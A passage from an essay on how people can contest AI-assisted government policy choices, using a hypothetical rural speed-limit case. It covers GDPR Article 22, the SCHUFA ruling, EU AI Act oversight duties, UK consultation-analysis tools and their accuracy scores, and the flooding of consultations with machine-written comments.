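If the search never found the lower limit, Lord Wilson's phrase fits badly, because nobody discarded that option. Lord Reed's "realistic alternatives" fits better, since a measure can be realistic even if the ministry has not thought of it. But neither judge was dealing with an option that had never occurred to the authority. The ministry could also argue that the lower limit was too obvious to need mentioning. Lord Wilson did consider whether Haringey's residents could have worked out the other options for themselves, but he also considered whether they could tell why the council had rejected them. Drivers know that governments can lower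 speed limits, but in this case neither they nor the ministry would know why the ministry had not proposed doing so.

### European rights that protect individuals

European law gives people rights against automated decisions, but these rarely apply to policy choices. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where the law allows such a decision, the person can usually contest it and ask for a human to intervene.

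In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this protection broadly in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a score predicting whether she would repay. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced the score and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. If the court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, she might have been unable to use her rights against either company, because SCHUFA would not have made the decision and the bank did not know how the score was calculated.

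The road-safety group can't rely on the SCHUFA reasoning, even though the transport minister also drew strongly on a machine's output. Article 22 protects people from decisions about them that use their data, and SCHUFA's score concerned one woman. The minister's ranking concerned cameras and junctions and came from published research, so someone living beside a dangerous road can't claim that it was a decision about her.

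The EU's AI Act has a similar limit. Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk AI systems that people can oversee effectively. It lists automation bias as something overseers should watch for, particularly when a system recommends decisions. Article 86 lets a person affected by certain decisions obtain an explanation of the AI system's role.

The Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring, welfare benefits, policing and border control, but not drawing up policy options for ministers. It includes safety components for managing road traffic, but not tools that suggest how to reduce road deaths. Article 86 excludes the traffic systems even though they are on the list.

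A 2026 amendment has delayed the duties. The National Law Review reported in July that the amendment moves the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for most listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 14 is among the postponed rules. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which applies from 2 August 2026 under the original timetable. However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are also postponed, so it probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

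### Getting the speed limit scored

Designers have proposed ways to make systems easier to challenge without waiting for a court. In *Contestable AI by Design* (2022), Kars Alfrink and colleagues drew five features from earlier research:

- safeguards built into the system
- controls that let people intervene in a decision
- explanations of how the system behaves
- a way to request human review
- tools that let outsiders scrutinise the system

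They also recommend practices for developers, such as involving people who disagree with one another and arranging outside oversight. Much of the research behind the framework concerns decisions about individuals. Human review alone might not help the road-safety group, because officials had already reviewed the list without noticing the gap. For policy options, a ministry could add a right to submit an alternative and have it scored by the same method as the others.

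Suppose the ministry publishes its four measures, scores and weights a month before the minister decides. The road-safety group proposes cutting the limit on rural roads from 60 to 50 miles an hour. It attaches studies and suggests the scores from the earlier example, which put the lower limit first with a total of 7.0. The ministry's engineers think many drivers would ignore the new limit, so they give it 6 for lives saved instead of 8. This reduces its total to 6.0, behind cameras and junctions.

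The group and the ministry now disagree about whether drivers would obey the limit. Police records or a trial could help settle this. An independent reviewer could check the evidence and give the minister both scores. She might still choose cameras, but she could then explain to parliament why she did not choose the limit.

The group could still lose under "the same method" if the tool's filter removed the lower limit as too unpopular. The right would therefore have to guarantee full scoring even for a measure that fails a filter. If a language model does the scoring, the proposal's wording might also affect the result, so someone should check whether a plainer description gets the same score.

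A review before the decision can still miss alternatives. Five independent inspectors examined the Stonehenge scheme between April and October 2019 and recommended refusing it. The minister overruled them, and the High Court found that the inspectors, like the minister, had not compared the alternatives. A reviewer of the minister's list would need an explicit instruction to look for missing measures and the power to have them scored.

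A published score could also help the group in court later. English judges must normally refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same without the unlawful conduct. The ministry would find it harder to argue that the outcome would have been the same if its own method had ranked the lower limit first.

### When software reads the replies

The group's proposal could still be overlooked if AI sorts the consultation responses. Consult, a tool built by the British government, groups responses into themes. The government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240. Experts spent 22 hours checking the results, and staff separately read the responses from stakeholders in detail.

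The announcement also states that Consult agreed with one or both of two groups of experts almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison flatters the tool, because matching either of two groups is easier than matching one in particular. A fairer comparison uses the F1 score, which penalises both missed themes and wrongly added ones:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

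P is the share of the tool's themes that the reviewer also chose, and R is the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool found. Consult's scores against the two groups were 0.79 and 0.82, still higher than the groups' score of 0.74 against each other, but by a smaller margin.

A tool can score well and still make the error that matters here, which is omitting a point someone raised. Suppose a villager writes that cameras cost too much, the lanes need lighting and the speed limit should be lower. If the tool records the first two points and misses the third, its precision is 1, its recall is 2/3 and its F1 score is 0.8.

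The government unit that built Consult tested it again on a consultation about disability benefits. In Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. In the main phase, reviewers left the tool's themes unchanged for 73% of responses and found no suitable theme for 4.5%. Accuracy was about the same for people with and without disabilities. But the reviewers edited the tool's answers instead of starting afresh, so they may have let some errors stand.

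The evaluators reasonably took the 4.5% as reassurance that the list had missed no common theme. But 4.5% of the responses in that phase is about 3,200, and these could include a policy option missing from the list. The evaluators also ignored themes found in fewer than 5% of responses when they checked whether the tool had ranked themes correctly. In Haringey, only about 1.6% of responses mentioned the alternatives that were central to the case.

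### The transport department's tool

Britain's Department for Transport has its own tool for analysing consultation responses, which had processed 200,000 of them by late 2025. According to the department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), language models extract themes, and officials then read a random sample of responses and revise the list. The models next decide by majority vote which themes each response mentions. Without human correction, the tool found about 75% of the themes that people had found. On live consultations it found 90% of the themes on the final list, but that figure was easier to reach because officials had seen the tool's list before drawing up the final one.

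Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* states that the tool was systematically less accurate for specific demographic groups. That misreports the evaluation, which found no evidence of systematic bias on the three questions it tested. The tool was less accurate on white respondents' answers than on those of Asian and mixed-ethnicity respondents, by less than three percentage points.

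The Department for Transport does not claim to have ruled out bias. It recruited the respondents through an online panel, and only 11 were aged 70 or over. It tested whether the tool assigned themes fairly, but not whether the tool missed some groups' concerns when drawing up the list of themes.

The tool searches separately for "golden insights", rare points that may matter for policy. This is a sensible safeguard, because reading a sample is a poor way to find them. If 20 of 1,287 responses mention an option, a random sample of 100 has about a one in five chance of including none of those 20.

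Consult has no appeals process for people who think the software has misread a response. The government's transparency record, DSIT's *Consult*, explains that this is because the tool makes no decisions, and leaves complaints to each department. Officials make the decisions, but they can't consider a suggestion if the tool keeps them from seeing it. Nesta found that this was why members of the public wanted more human checking on sensitive and local issues. They also worried that a model from an American company might be politically biased.

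In its *AI Public Disclosure Statement*, Transport for London tells people that software may read their answers and promises to remove their names first. A department could go further by showing each person the themes it assigned to their response and letting them correct any that are wrong.

### Flooding a consultation

AI also makes it easy to write responses. Even before chatbots, New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on a 2017 American proposal about internet regulation were fake. One college student submitted over 7.7 million of them. In 2019 another student, Max Weiss, used a language model to write 1,001 comments on a health proposal in Idaho, more than half the total. When he later asked people to tell such comments from genuine ones, they did no better than chance.

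The same technology helps people who have a real objection but no lawyer. In 2025 *The Guardian* reported on Objector, a British service that uses AI to find grounds for opposing planning applications and draft objections. If a ministry rejected every machine-written letter, it would miss some of the objections it most needs to hear.

Campaign letters can also be hard to sort. When Consult analysed responses from a campaign about disability benefits, Incubator for AI found F1 scores of 0.46 and 0.42 against two reviewers. The reviewers scored 0.48 against each other. In a later phase the tool scored 0.86 against a single reviewer, but it is unclear how much of that improvement came from the tool.

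Flooding a consultation with machine-written letters has more effect when officials count how often each theme appears. Suppose 200 of 1,000 genuine responses ask for a lower speed limit. If someone adds 4,000 machine-written letters about other matters, the share asking for the limit falls from 20% to 4%. The transport department's guidance already discourages officials from treating such percentages as exact, because the people who reply are not a representative sample.

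One good response is enough to alert the ministry to a missing option, so a ministry that looks for new proposals as well as counting themes is harder to overwhelm. But if it promised to score every proposal, someone could send it 500 machine-written measures in a week. The ministry could merge near-duplicates and ask for evidence that each measure had worked somewhere. However, merging could again hide a distinct measure, and asking for evidence would exclude any measure that nobody had tried.
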